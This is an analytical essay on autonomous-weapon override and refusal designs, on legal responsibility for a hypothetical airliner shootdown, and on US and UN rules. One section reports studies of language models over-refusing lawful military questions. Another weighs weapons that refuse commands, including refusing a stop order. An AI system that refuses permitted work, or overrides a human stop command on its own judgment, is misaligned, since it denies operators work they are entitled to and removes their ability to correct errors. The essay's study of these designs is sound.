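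*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a second component, the responsibility adviser, which handles disagreements between the governor and the humans. It provides a negative and a positive override. In *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin compares the negative override to a big red button marked "don't shoot". The operator uses the positive override to insist that the robot can engage when it reports that it can't.

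The operator can use the negative override alone and at once. The positive override needs coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator must also read and tick off an explanation of each constraint the attack would violate, and the software then notifies higher authorities. These steps could take far longer than a raid allows.

The software combines the governor's decision with the override using the logical operation "exclusive or", so the override reverses whatever the governor decided.

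| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

Taken literally, this logic has a dangerous flaw. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses the red button. The override is now on, so the robot cannot fire. Then an ambulance pulls up beside the target and the governor withdraws its permission. If the override is still on, the result changes to "can fire". The software could avoid this by clearing the override whenever the governor's decision changes, but then the operator's stop would lapse too. Two separate inputs would be safer:

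can fire = (governor permits **or** two people override) **and not** stop

By 2009, the team had built only the part of the adviser that ran before a mission. It checked that the user had authority and training, displayed the mission's obligations one by one along with any new prohibitions, and had the user type a name to accept responsibility. In a trial, an experimenter played a novice user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared for two missions. The trial did not test whether such warnings change anyone's decision.

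Arkin and colleagues also suggest that it may be wise to leave out the positive override. Nobody could then override the robot's prohibitions, and it could "only err on the side of not firing".

### The minimally just weapon

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) say that a machine is prone to error if it reasons about everything the law permits, as Arkin's governor is meant to. They propose a "minimally just" weapon that checks only for a short list of things it must not hit. People choose the target and send its details to the weapon, which then checks the target area for signs of surrender, protected sites, and protected symbols such as the red cross. If it finds any of these unexpectedly, it disobeys the order, switches to a failsafe behaviour its designers specified, and logs the event.

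Because the weapon reacts only to emblems it encounters "unexpectedly", planners can overrule the refusal before launch by approving a strike with the emblem in mind. They might do this if they have evidence that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz describe no way to overrule the refusal in flight. This approach spares the weapon from having to judge whether an emblem is genuine. But if the planners are wrong about the store, they have removed the protection from a real hospital.

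The check can fail in other ways. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that an image classifier classified every one as a 45 mph speed sign. A second group found that a detector, which must first locate the sign in the scene, still recognised the altered signs every time. Tests on a few road signs are weak evidence of how well a missile would identify objects through smoke, and Galliott and Scholz agree that the question needs more research.

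False alarms could also stop lawful strikes. Suppose that 10 strikes in 10,000 would hit an unexpected protected object, and that the check catches 90% of these but also wrongly aborts 1% of the rest. It would prevent nine unlawful strikes and about 100 lawful ones. Many commanders would accept that for a bombing campaign, but they would be less willing to accept it for interceptors defending a town.

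The design would help very little with the battery's IFF fault. Galliott and Scholz also want to prevent attacks on friendly forces, but a friendly fighter displays neither a red cross nor a sign of surrender. A radar-guided missile also could not detect a cross painted on an air ambulance, so the aircraft would have to transmit a signal that the missile could receive.

### Which refusals a user may overrule

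Slavkovik and colleagues describe a life cycle for commands to any autonomous machine. The machine checks whether a command is feasible, then safe, then consistent with legal and ethical norms, and finally efficient given the machine's other tasks. If the command fails a check, the machine refuses and gives the reason. The user can contest the refusal, which starts another round of deliberation. To overrule a refusal about safety or efficiency, the user has to show authority and accept liability. A refusal on legal or ethical grounds calls for a longer dialogue.

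| Reason for the refusal | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The command is not feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | Only in an emergency |
| The command is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The command is inefficient | Only in an emergency |

The reasoning behind the first two kinds of danger is about consent. A user can accept a risk to himself or herself, but workers standing near an industrial robot have not accepted the risk that its operator wants to take. (Slavkovik and colleagues do not apply this consistently. In one of their examples a robot guide dog refuses to lead its blind owner into the path of a speeding car, and they say the owner should have no power to overrule it.)

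The battery's overheating motor endangers the machine. Because a raid is an emergency, the commander may overrule the weapon's refusal to keep the launcher turning.

The misfire endangers the soldiers by the launcher. Even if they belong to the crew, they count as part of the surroundings, because the user is the person who gives the command, and that person is in the cabin. The battery should refuse for as long as the soldiers are there. Once they have moved away, the main danger is to the launcher and its remaining missiles, and the commander may overrule the refusal as an emergency.

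The IFF fault endangers friendly pilots and civilians. They are also part of the surroundings, so the battery should drop out of automatic mode, and no commander should be able to prevent it.

That last result is too simple for weapons. The examples Slavkovik and colleagues use are household robots, a nurse robot and driverless taxis, and a well-designed taxi endangers nobody around it. A weapon is meant to endanger part of its surroundings, so the table, applied literally, would have the battery refuse every shot, with no appeal.

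Designers could exclude lawful targets from "the surroundings", but debris from a drone that the battery shoots down may still land on the town. They would therefore need to set a level of risk to bystanders above which nobody may overrule the battery's refusal. The table also covers only the dangers of obeying, although refusing can harm the surroundings too. If the battery refuses to stay in automatic mode, a cruise missile may get through and kill people nearby.

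Some commands fit two rows with opposite rules. An order to shoot down an airliner is both dangerous to the surroundings and illegal. No user may override a refusal based on danger to the surroundings, but a user who accepts liability may override one based on illegality. Slavkovik and colleagues do not specify which row takes precedence. A weapon should follow the stricter one, because otherwise a commander willing to face trial could use it to commit a war crime.

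A machine also has to choose which commands to check, since checking all of them would slow it down. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest a fixed list, thresholds such as a low battery, or a pattern the machine learns by initially checking commands at random. For a weapon, the fixed list is the easiest to test and the easiest for a crew to remember, although it will miss cases nobody foresaw. Random checks would make the delay before a shot unpredictable.

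### The one-way rule

A refusal can itself be a fault. To limit the damage, designers could adopt a one-way rule, under which a refusal may only reduce the force a weapon uses and may never block a stop command. A weapon could then refuse to fire, to stay in automatic mode or to widen its target list, but not to cease fire. Arkin's design follows this rule if its designers leave out the positive override and ensure that a stop command always takes precedence. Although his governor treats some attacks as obligatory, the operator can stop them at once.

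The rule works well for an armed drone over a town, where a mistaken refusal usually means one missed target. A ship's gun is a harder case. If it refuses to fire at an incoming missile because it has failed a self-test, it follows the rule, but the ship may be lost. The rule limits the force a weapon can use as a result of refusing, but not the deaths a refusal can cause.

Suppose the gun is firing and the operator orders it to stop because a friendly helicopter is crossing its line of fire. The gun's software calculates that the missile will hit if the gun stops. A designer might want the gun to refuse, and Galliott and Scholz describe a "maximally just" machine that would ensure obligatory lethal action. But the operator may have seen something that the gun's sensors missed. If the software can refuse a stop command, it can also refuse one when it has mistaken the helicopter for the missile,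 and then nobody can correct the error. That is a good reason to keep the rule against refusing stop commands even for defensive weapons, although ships might be lost as a result.

The rule does not determine when a weapon should refuse. In the earlier calculation, a battery that refused to stay in automatic mode after one failed IFF test would comply with the rule but double the expected deaths. A partial refusal, which kept automatic mode only for objects that fly like cruise missiles, would reduce expected deaths.

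Stop commands also need some protection from the enemy, who could otherwise shut down the battery by radio. The weapon has to check that a stop command is genuine, but a fault in that check could block a real one. A wired button in the cabin avoids most of this problem for the battery, but not for a remote drone.

### Language models as command interpreters

The designs above require the weapon to identify which command it has received, but a shouted "suppress" could mean more than one. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, could prompt the commander to specify the alarm and the command, then pass the answer to the weapon's control software. But companies train general-purpose models to decline some requests, so such a model might refuse an order that the weapon's own rules allow.

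Three studies report very different rates. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 34 models, three of them military, on questions written by U.S. Army veterans.

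| Source | Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and colleagues | Refused | 0% | 1.7% (Qwen 3 Next 80B) |
| Li and colleagues | Refused | 0.7% (Qwen3.5-4B) | 18.4% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* | Not answered | 33.3% (DeepSeek R1) | 98.5% (GPT-5 Nano) |

The last row includes evasive replies, blank replies and cases where the model didn't know the answer, so it overstates outright refusals. Even so, the questions clearly affect refusal rates as much as the model does. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of the multiple-choice questions but left a third of the veterans' questions unanswered. Johns and colleagues had reviewed their questions to keep out violence, which probably lowered their refusal rates.

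None of the three measured how often models refuse orders to a weapon. The multiple-choice questions come closest to a set of purely lawful requests. The battle scenarios contain legal traps, such as human shields and protected sites, so some refusals there may have been right.

Even a low refusal rate can make a refusal likely over many orders. If a model refuses 1.7% of orders and a commander gives 40 in a raid, there is about a 50% chance of at least one refusal, assuming refusals are independent. In practice they cluster. Johns and colleagues found that some models refused questions about weapons control status, apparently because of terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", which air-defence crews use all the time.

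Refusals also seem to depend more on the topic than on the danger. Li and colleagues report that the three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was comparable. They conclude that refusal rates are unrelated to how well a model follows the law, but their figures support this only for the larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused less often than GPT-5.4 Pro and complied with the law more often (92.0% against 88.5%), but the three smallest models refused least and complied only 31% to 38.5% of the time. A panel of three AI models scored compliance, and all three were also among the models tested.

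Only those three smallest models might fit inside a launcher or a control cabin. On a gaming laptop, they averaged between 17 and 31 seconds per decision, depending on how much the researchers had compressed them. Translating a short order should be quicker than planning a battle, but an operator who needs to approve a shot every five seconds has little time to wait.

A language model is therefore poorly suited to making the refusal. Johns and colleagues recommend a separate checker that tests a model's output against military rules and passes doubtful cases to a human. In the battery, the model could propose one of the five commands for the operator to confirm. Fixed software with a short list of rules could then accept or refuse it. The stop command should bypass the model, because a model that declines orders containing the word "engage" might also decline an order to disengage.

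## Who is responsible when an overridden alarm was right

Suppose the hypothetical battery cannot refuse an override. When its IFF self-test fails, the commander orders the operator to suppress the alarm, and the operator bypasses the interlock to keep the battery in automatic mode. This time the alarm is right. Seven minutes later, an airliner evacuating 150 civilians comes within range. Its transponder answers the battery's challenge, but the faulty IFF set does not register the reply. The battery classifies the airliner as hostile and shoots it down, killing everyone on board.

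The commander and the operator are the obvious people to blame, but the officer who accepted the battery into service and the manufacturer that designed its alarm may also share responsibility. Lawyers have little precedent for dividing the blame. Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that no one had been prosecuted for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems.

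The state that owns the battery is the easiest party to hold to account. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the principle that a state is responsible for any internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI. The state may therefore owe the families compensation even if no individual has committed a crime.

### Giving an order and failing to supervise

A commander can be directly liable for a crime, for example by committing it, ordering it or helping with it. A commander can also be criminally liable under command responsibility for failing to act over crimes by subordinates. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), if a court establishes both forms of liability for the same conduct, direct liability takes precedence and the commander's rank counts towards a heavier sentence.

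Since this commander gave an order, the prosecution would naturally allege direct liability. It would first have to show that the attack was the commander's act. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that treat a strike as the weapon's own act, and Bo cites her view that it is unclear whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of its user or commander. The override makes this easier to prove, because the commander intervened to keep the battery choosing its own targets. But an order to suppress an alarm is still quite different from an order to attack an airliner.

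A court would have to judge the order by what the commander knew when giving it, so the 150 deaths do not show that it was criminal either. Corn (2024) points out in *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects, and Criminal Accountability* that the law almost always defines war crimes of this kind by conduct, not result. If the order was criminal, it might still have been criminal had the missile missed.

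### Whether suppressing the alarm breaches Article 57

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, sets out in Article 57 what attackers must do to avoid harming them. (The treaty counts defensive fire as an attack.) Three of its duties matter here:

- **Constant care.** Armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians.
- **Verification.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose methods that minimise harm to civilians.
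- **Cancellation.** Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Article 57 also has a separate clause for operations at sea or in the air, which requires "all reasonable precautions". That standard may apply to an airliner in flight, and it is arguably a little looser. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it supports many of its provisions, according to *Command Responsibility* (2021).

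The breach is more convincingly placed at the bypass of the interlock, seven minutes before the shot, than at the failure to cancel the attack. With the interlock active, the operator would have had to approve the shot, and might have noticed that the aircraft was flying like an airliner when the evacuation flight was due. The bypass removed that check, so it engages the duties of verification and constant care. Read literally, the duty to cancel never arose, because nobody in the cabin realised that the target was an airliner and so nothing had "become apparent". But that reading would reward a commander for switching off the source of the warning.

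The commander could not easily plead ignorance of the interlock's purpose. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, Spadaro (2023) argues that the duty of constant care implicitly requires soldiers and commanders to understand how their weapons work.

A better defence is that verification was not feasible, because the operator could not have approved every shot in time. This defence is much weaker if the battery had the restricted mode discussed earlier, which stays automatic only against objects that fly like cruise missiles, because the commander then had a feasible precaution and did not use it. A designer who adds a narrower override like this one therefore raises the standard of care that a court can expect from the commander.

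Responsibility also depends on what "suppress" meant. The full bypass is the hardest to defend. Silencing the alarm would have left the interlock in place, so it would probably not have breached Article 57. An order to engage one object that had the speed and course of a cruise missile would have had independent evidence to support it.

Even if the commander breached Article 57, the breach is not by itself a crime. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), criminalises a failure to take precautions. Neither treaty defines a separate war crime of attacking without distinguishing civilians from military targets. International courts have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. This creates another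 difficulty, because a person who attacks civilians deliberately has a different state of mind from one who fires without checking.

### Intent, recklessness and negligence

The Rome Statute requires "intent and knowledge" for criminal responsibility unless another provision applies. Spadaro notes that the ICC's appeals judges have interpreted this to mean that a person must be virtually certain a future event will occur. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) describes this as a strict reading that excludes recklessness, and notes that the court reaffirmed it in the Katanga case. Bo reports that opinions still differ on whether people who foresee a harmful outcome and accept the risk meet this requirement.

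Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" in defining grave breaches, the violations that states must punish as crimes. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol interprets the word to include recklessness.

| The commander's state of mind | Rome Statute, attacking civilians | Protocol I, grave breach |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to shoot down the airliner | Guilty | Guilty |
| Was virtually certain it would happen | Guilty | Guilty |
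| Saw a serious risk and went ahead | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Never considered the risk, but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Virtual certainty is a hard standard to meet. On the earlier figures for the evacuation flight, a battery left in automatic mode had about a 0.3% chance of shooting the flight down after one failed self-test and about a 5% chance after two independent failures. Even a commander who knew that the IFF set was broken and that the airliner was about to arrive would have foreseen only a 50% chance of hitting it, and would probably be acquitted on the ICC's current reading.

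A recklessness standard gives a more sensible range of answers. After one failed test, automatic mode still led to fewer deaths on average than manual approval, so a reasonable officer might have taken the risk. After two failed tests, it led to far more deaths, and going ahead looks reckless. Courts would need to know how many tests had failed and whether the commander knew about the flight, although they do not decide cases by adding up expected deaths.

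Bo expects the law to put more weight on knowledge and risk as people supervise weapons more and aim them less. A court would then ask whether the person could foresee and understand the danger to civilians.

National courts can apply other rules. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine, and held that mistaking it for a military aircraft was no defence. But the men lacked the immunity that soldiers in a lawful armed force normally have for acts of war, and that the battery's commander could claim. The case also did not involve an autonomous weapon.

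### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

The virtual-certainty standard is so demanding that command responsibility looks attractive to prosecutors, because it applies to a commander who merely "should have known". Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty only if all of these are true:

1. The commander had effective control over certain forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the ICC can try.
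3. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control them properly.
4. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
5. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to report it to the authorities.

Not every tribunal requires the third element. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required no causal link between a superior's failure to prevent a crime and the crime itself, according to a digest by the Case Matrix Network.

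In the airliner case, the second element is the obstacle because the operator, who bypassed the interlock, almost certainly did not intend to kill civilians. If the operator committed no crime, the commander cannot be guilty of failing to prevent one. Some lawyers have therefore proposed treating the weapon as the subordinate.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders can be responsible for autonomous cyber weapons as they are for subordinates. Soldiers make independent decisions but still count as subordinates because a system of command directs, monitors and corrects them. An autonomous weapon works within the same system, except that commanders control it by technical means. Buchan and Tsagourias also think a commander can be responsible if the weapon carries out only the physical part of the crime, such as hitting civilians. They compare this to a case where a soldier is excused because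 of diminished mental capacity, but the superior who could have prevented the crime is still punished.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose something similar for the AI systems that recommend targets to human officers. They call these systems "digital subordinates". Since nobody can discipline software, they propose punishing the people behind it.

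Spadaro rejects treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility, for two main reasons. The doctrine requires effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes, punish them or refer them for prosecution. A commander can replace or reprogram a weapon but cannot punish it or hand it over to a prosecutor, and so could never carry out some of the duties the doctrine imposes. The subordinate must also commit a complete crime, including its mental element, and a machine has no criminal intent. She finds the comparison with an excused soldier weak because excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form the intent.

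Spadaro describes the present law more accurately. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI cannot form intent, so there is no crime the commander should have prevented unless judges drop the intent requirement. Courts or governments could drop it, but commanders would then face conviction for serious war crimes because of negligence, even when nobody under them had committed a crime.

The analogy also fits an overridden alarm badly. If a soldier reported that he could no longer tell friend from foe and his commander ordered him to keep shooting, we would blame the commander for giving that order, and hardly at all for failing to supervise the soldier.

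Command responsibility is more useful against the commander's own superior. Suppose a brigade commander learns after the shootdown that crews throughout the brigade bypass the same interlock. Spadaro argues that a first malfunction may involve no crime but puts everyone on notice. If an operator then uses the faulty weapon with the state of mind that a war crime requires, the superior can be liable for not preventing the crime, even if he punishes the operator afterwards. To prevent such a crime, the superior may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed.

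### The operator who pressed the button

The operator carried out the bypass, so the log probably contains the operator's name. Under the Rome Statute, obeying an order can excuse a war crime if the person had a legal duty to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to suppress an alarm that is usually false would rarely be manifestly unlawful.

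A prosecutor might instead charge the operator with failing to stop the engagement. Bo finds the law on such omissions unsettled. Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when someone had a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about the legal effect of that deletion.

The operator must also have been able to act. Bo's *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023) argues that the ability to supervise, intervene and stop an attack should be a precondition for liability in at least some cases, and calls for a treaty obligation to ensure that people have that ability. In the hypothetical battery, the operator had a stop button but only a few seconds to use it, with dozens of other objects on the screen.

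Operators may still get the blame for overriding an alarm that was right. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation and responsibility, found that responsibility for aviation accidents stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Bo also cites the idea of a "forced error", a mistake by the last person in the chain that earlier choices in the system had made inevitable. When an operator has seen twenty false alarms a week and his commander is shouting at him to clear the next one, overriding it is close to a forced error.

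### The officer who accepted the weapon and the manufacturer

Suppose the test results showed that only about one IFF alarm in twenty would be real and that crews could bypass the interlock indefinitely, and the accepting officer approved the battery anyway. That decision seems at least as blameworthy as the commander's, because the officer had time to think, while the commander decided in a few seconds during a raid.

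Prosecution would still be difficult. States have to review the legality of new weapons, and Bo quotes Gaeta's suggestion that a reviewer who seriously violates this duty could be criminally responsible. But the battery is not an illegal weapon, and the officer neither ordered the bypass nor knew that it would happen. Dismissal or an official reprimand is much more likely.

Scharf and Bazzy would go further and treat procurement officers and developers as commanders, because their choices shape what the weapon attacks. But influence over a weapon's design is different from effective control over the people using it, since an engineer, for example, cannot order a crew to cease fire.

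Spadaro sets out what a prosecutor would need to convict a developer of a war crime. The laws of war must have applied at the relevant time, which is doubtful if the engineer wrote the software in peacetime. The developer's conduct must be linked to the armed conflict and have contributed causally to the crime, and the developer must have had the required state of mind. An engineer who deliberately programmed the battery to attack airliners might meet these conditions, but one who chose a poor alarm threshold would not.

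The ICC cannot try companies. American law allows criminal charges against a corporation for what its agents do on its behalf, while German criminal law requires personal blame and so excludes companies.

Civil claims are another possibility. In an article by the Future of Life Institute, the robotics scholar Peter Asaro says liability is much less clear for autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars. Companies such as Volvo have said that they will accept full responsibility for accidental harm from their cars, which gives them a reason to make the cars safe. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people on Iran Air flight 655 sued the American government and companies that helped build the air-defence system of the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that had shot the plane down. An American appeals court rejected their claims. If other courts take the same approach, the families of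 the 150 passengers may have little chance of winning a claim against the manufacturer of the invented battery.

### The responsibility gap

It is quite possible that nobody will go to prison for the airliner. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that this kind of gap in responsibility makes it unethical to fight with autonomous weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths. He argued that the programmers cannot predict what a sufficiently autonomous weapon will do, its commander does not control which target it chooses, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

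Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, replies that the gap already exists. A soldier who destroys a bus because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen the gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo objects that the existing gap is a poor excuse for another. She also doubts that anyone can compare the two, because there are few statistics on human targeting errors and most failures will involve both people and machines. In the airliner case, for example, the IFF set failed, but the operator might have caught the error when asked for approval if the commander had not ordered the bypass.

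*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) takes the more traditional position that AI continues a long trend, from artillery to precision missiles, of distancing those who use force from those who suffer it, and does not fundamentally change the moral structure of responsibility.

Sparrow's argument works best for a weapon that makes an unpredictable mistake without warning. According to Opinio Juris' *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), people are less able to foresee the effects of their actions when autonomous processes intervene. An alarm restores some of that foresight. A commander who overrides it has been warned of a specific fault and its danger, and has chosen to continue. The commander can therefore be blamed morally, even if criminal law requires more certainty than a usually false alarm can give.

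### How the design changes who gets the blame

If the log shows that the screen displayed "civilian aircraft may look hostile" and that the operator confirmed it, the operator can hardly claim to have had no warning. The log proves much less about what was known by a commander who shouted the order from across the cabin. A design that records only the operator's name therefore shifts blame from the commander to the operator. Requiring the commander's own key or code for an IFF override would correct this.

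If the operator stopped the log, prosecutors would have to rely on the memories of people who may fear prosecution themselves. Scharf and Bazzy want investigators to reconstruct events from recorded data, which is impossible if the crew can switch off the recording. They also point out that commanders have a duty to seek information reasonably available to them. But that duty belongs to command responsibility, so it would not easily help convict a commander of a direct crime. Keeping the log out of the crew's control is a more dependable solution.

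Frequent false alarms weaken the case against a commander who overrode a real one, because he can honestly say he thought it was false. They also strengthen the case against the manufacturer and the accepting officer, who knew or could have worked out how such an alarm would affect a crew. The average false-alarm rate can mislead a court, however, because the alarm is far more credible just after an explosion near the antenna mast. A commander who had felt one would have a much weaker excuse, so the log should include events like nearby explosions as well as alarms.

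Refusal would move part of the decision to the designers. Suppose the battery had dropped out of automatic mode despite the commander's order, and a cruise missile had got through and killed a family in the town. The designers would have contributed to those deaths by making the refusal final. They would face almost no risk of a war crimes charge, because the relevant crimes cover attacks, not failures to defend. A manufacturer that cares mainly about its own liability therefore has a reason to choose refusal even when it leads to more deaths.

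If the engineers had analysed the IFF bypass and put it on a list of overrides permitted in battle, the commander could fairly argue that they had already judged the risk acceptable.

### Deciding before the raid

Responsibility would be easier to assign if people made the hard choices before combat. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems, modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. People with the authority to command would agree beforehand, with expert advice, on what a weapon may do when events move too fast for deliberation.

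Before signing the directive, the signatories would need experience with the weapon in training, trials and simulation. For a fast weapon, Devitt suggests slowing the simulation down so they can work through each decision. The directive would act as a kind of contract. If something went wrong, investigators could compare what happened with what the signatories had agreed.

A directive for the battery might restrict automatic mode to missile-like objects after one failed IFF test and require approval of every shot after two. It might also forbid any bypass while an evacuation flight is due. A commander who then ordered a full bypass would be violating a directive he had signed, which would be useful evidence that he had understood the risk. If he followed the directive and the airliner was still lost, responsibility would shift towards everyone who had approved the directive.

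Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, leaves the specific legal and ethical requirements to others, and accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. A commander could also use a vague directive as an excuse, saying that the battery had permission to fire.

The medical comparison has a more basic weakness, because a patient who signs an advance care directive is deciding about his or her own body. The people who signed here were deciding how much danger to impose on the airliner's passengers, who had signed nothing. A civil aviation authority could represent the passengers in the planning, for example by insisting that the battery receive the times of all civilian flights and leave automatic mode whenever one is due.

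## What governments require

The people who sign an advance control directive for the battery must follow the rules their government has already accepted. In the United States, these include the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A UN group of government experts adopted a text in September 2026. Its draft from the previous December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers the same ground as the American directive. Neither the directive nor the draft has a rule on overriding an alarm.

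| | American directive | UN experts' draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning the operator | Weapons must give "transparent feedback on system status" | States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" |
| Overriding an alarm | No rule | No rule |
| Stopping the weapon | Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating functions | States should ensure timely deactivation, self-destruction or something similar |
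| Keeping records | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and data | States must be able to investigate and report incidents that may break the law |
| Whom it binds | The U.S. Department of Defense | Nobody |

### The American directive

Under the directive, the display must make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take itself. A battery that left automatic mode without alerting the operator would break this rule, because the operator would not know that every shot now needed approval. The directive is less clear about whether designers may include a button that hides alarms. The display gives accurate feedback until someone presses the button, and the directive does not cover what happens afterwards.

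Designers must also provide "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". This presumably applies to functions such as automatic targeting, but the directive does not define "system functions", and an IFF interlock is arguably one. If so, the clause would require designers to let the operator bypass the interlock, which seems an odd result for a policy meant to reduce unintended engagements.

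A more helpful clause requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask the operator when it cannot keep within its commander's limits. If the IFF self-test fails and the battery asks the operator what to do about one incoming object, an order to continue is the input the clause calls for, so the battery can obey it and still comply. A bypass ordered ten minutes earlier fits the clause much less well, because the operator knew nothing about that object at the time. The overheating motor triggers the clause only if the heat would stop the launcher from finishing the engagement in time.

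American policy requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. If those safety rules forbid firing from a launcher with a possible misfire, a commander who orders it violates the policy even if the software allows it. If the safety rules allow the override in battle, the policy does not specifically forbid it.

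Hiding an alarm could also change which approvals the battery needs. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend manned installations against fast or massed attacks, and this exemption probably covers the battery. But such a weapon must, by definition, let its operator intervene when it fails, and an operator who cannot see the failure may not know to intervene.

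A crew that hid the IFF alarm for a whole watch might therefore be using the battery outside the exemption. The heads of the major American commands must prevent such use unless the senior officials approve it. A lawyer for the crew could reply that the definition concerns the weapon's design, which silencing one alarm does not change.

The directive's requirements for records are loose. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the weapon's technology and data sources, to a degree appropriate to the harm an unintended engagement could cause. The directive does not expressly require a log of alarms and overrides, or forbid a crew to switch off such a log. An auditor would need one to find out why a battery had fired on an airliner, so the audit requirement arguably implies it.

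The directive binds the military services and the rest of the Department of Defense, but not other countries' armed forces. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The rules on displays and ending engagements would still apply, but the senior officials would not have to check that the weapon met them.

These clauses may soon change. The White House's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Just Security's proposals for the update concern definitions, such as how narrowly an operator must specify a group of targets, and would leave the clauses on status and deactivation unchanged.

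The directive also sets a general standard, that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but a designer cannot work out from it how much the operator has to know about a fault. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

### What the UN experts agreed

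The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to a UN transcript of the chair's remarks, the group had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The experts could therefore agree on the wording without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

The December draft states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. It lists measures that states should take, including ensuring that people can switch the weapons off in time "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

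The words "and/or" weaken this clause considerably, because a drone that destroys itself after nine hours would satisfy it even if nobody could recall the drone before then. That would not help an operator who has just noticed that the target recogniser is failing and needs to stop the drone immediately.

When Human Rights Watch (2026) summarised the clause, just before the experts adopted their final text, the clause still covered the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch, the experts affirmed in the adopted text that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It does not list the deactivation clause among the provisions they cut, so the clause probably survived, though perhaps in different words.

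The late draft also called for assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. This could conflict with designing a weapon to reject operator commands. Taken literally, it might prevent the battery from leaving automatic mode by itself when the IFF self-test fails.

The December wording is narrower, covering only significant changes that the weapon makes without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This suggests the drafters were worried about weapons that learn to attack new targets. A fallback that engineers programmed before the mission is arguably not a change made by the weapon. Negotiators could remove the doubt by adding that a weapon may always reduce the force it is allowed to use, in line with the one-way rule described earlier.

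The draft also prohibits states from using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. This could apply to an overridden alarm, although the draft does not mention alarms. A commander who knows that the IFF set has failed can no longer be confident which aircraft the battery will attack, so leaving the battery in full automatic mode might be prohibited, but using it against one object that is clearly a cruise missile would not be. The case for prohibition is much weaker after a single failed self-test, which is usually a false alarm.

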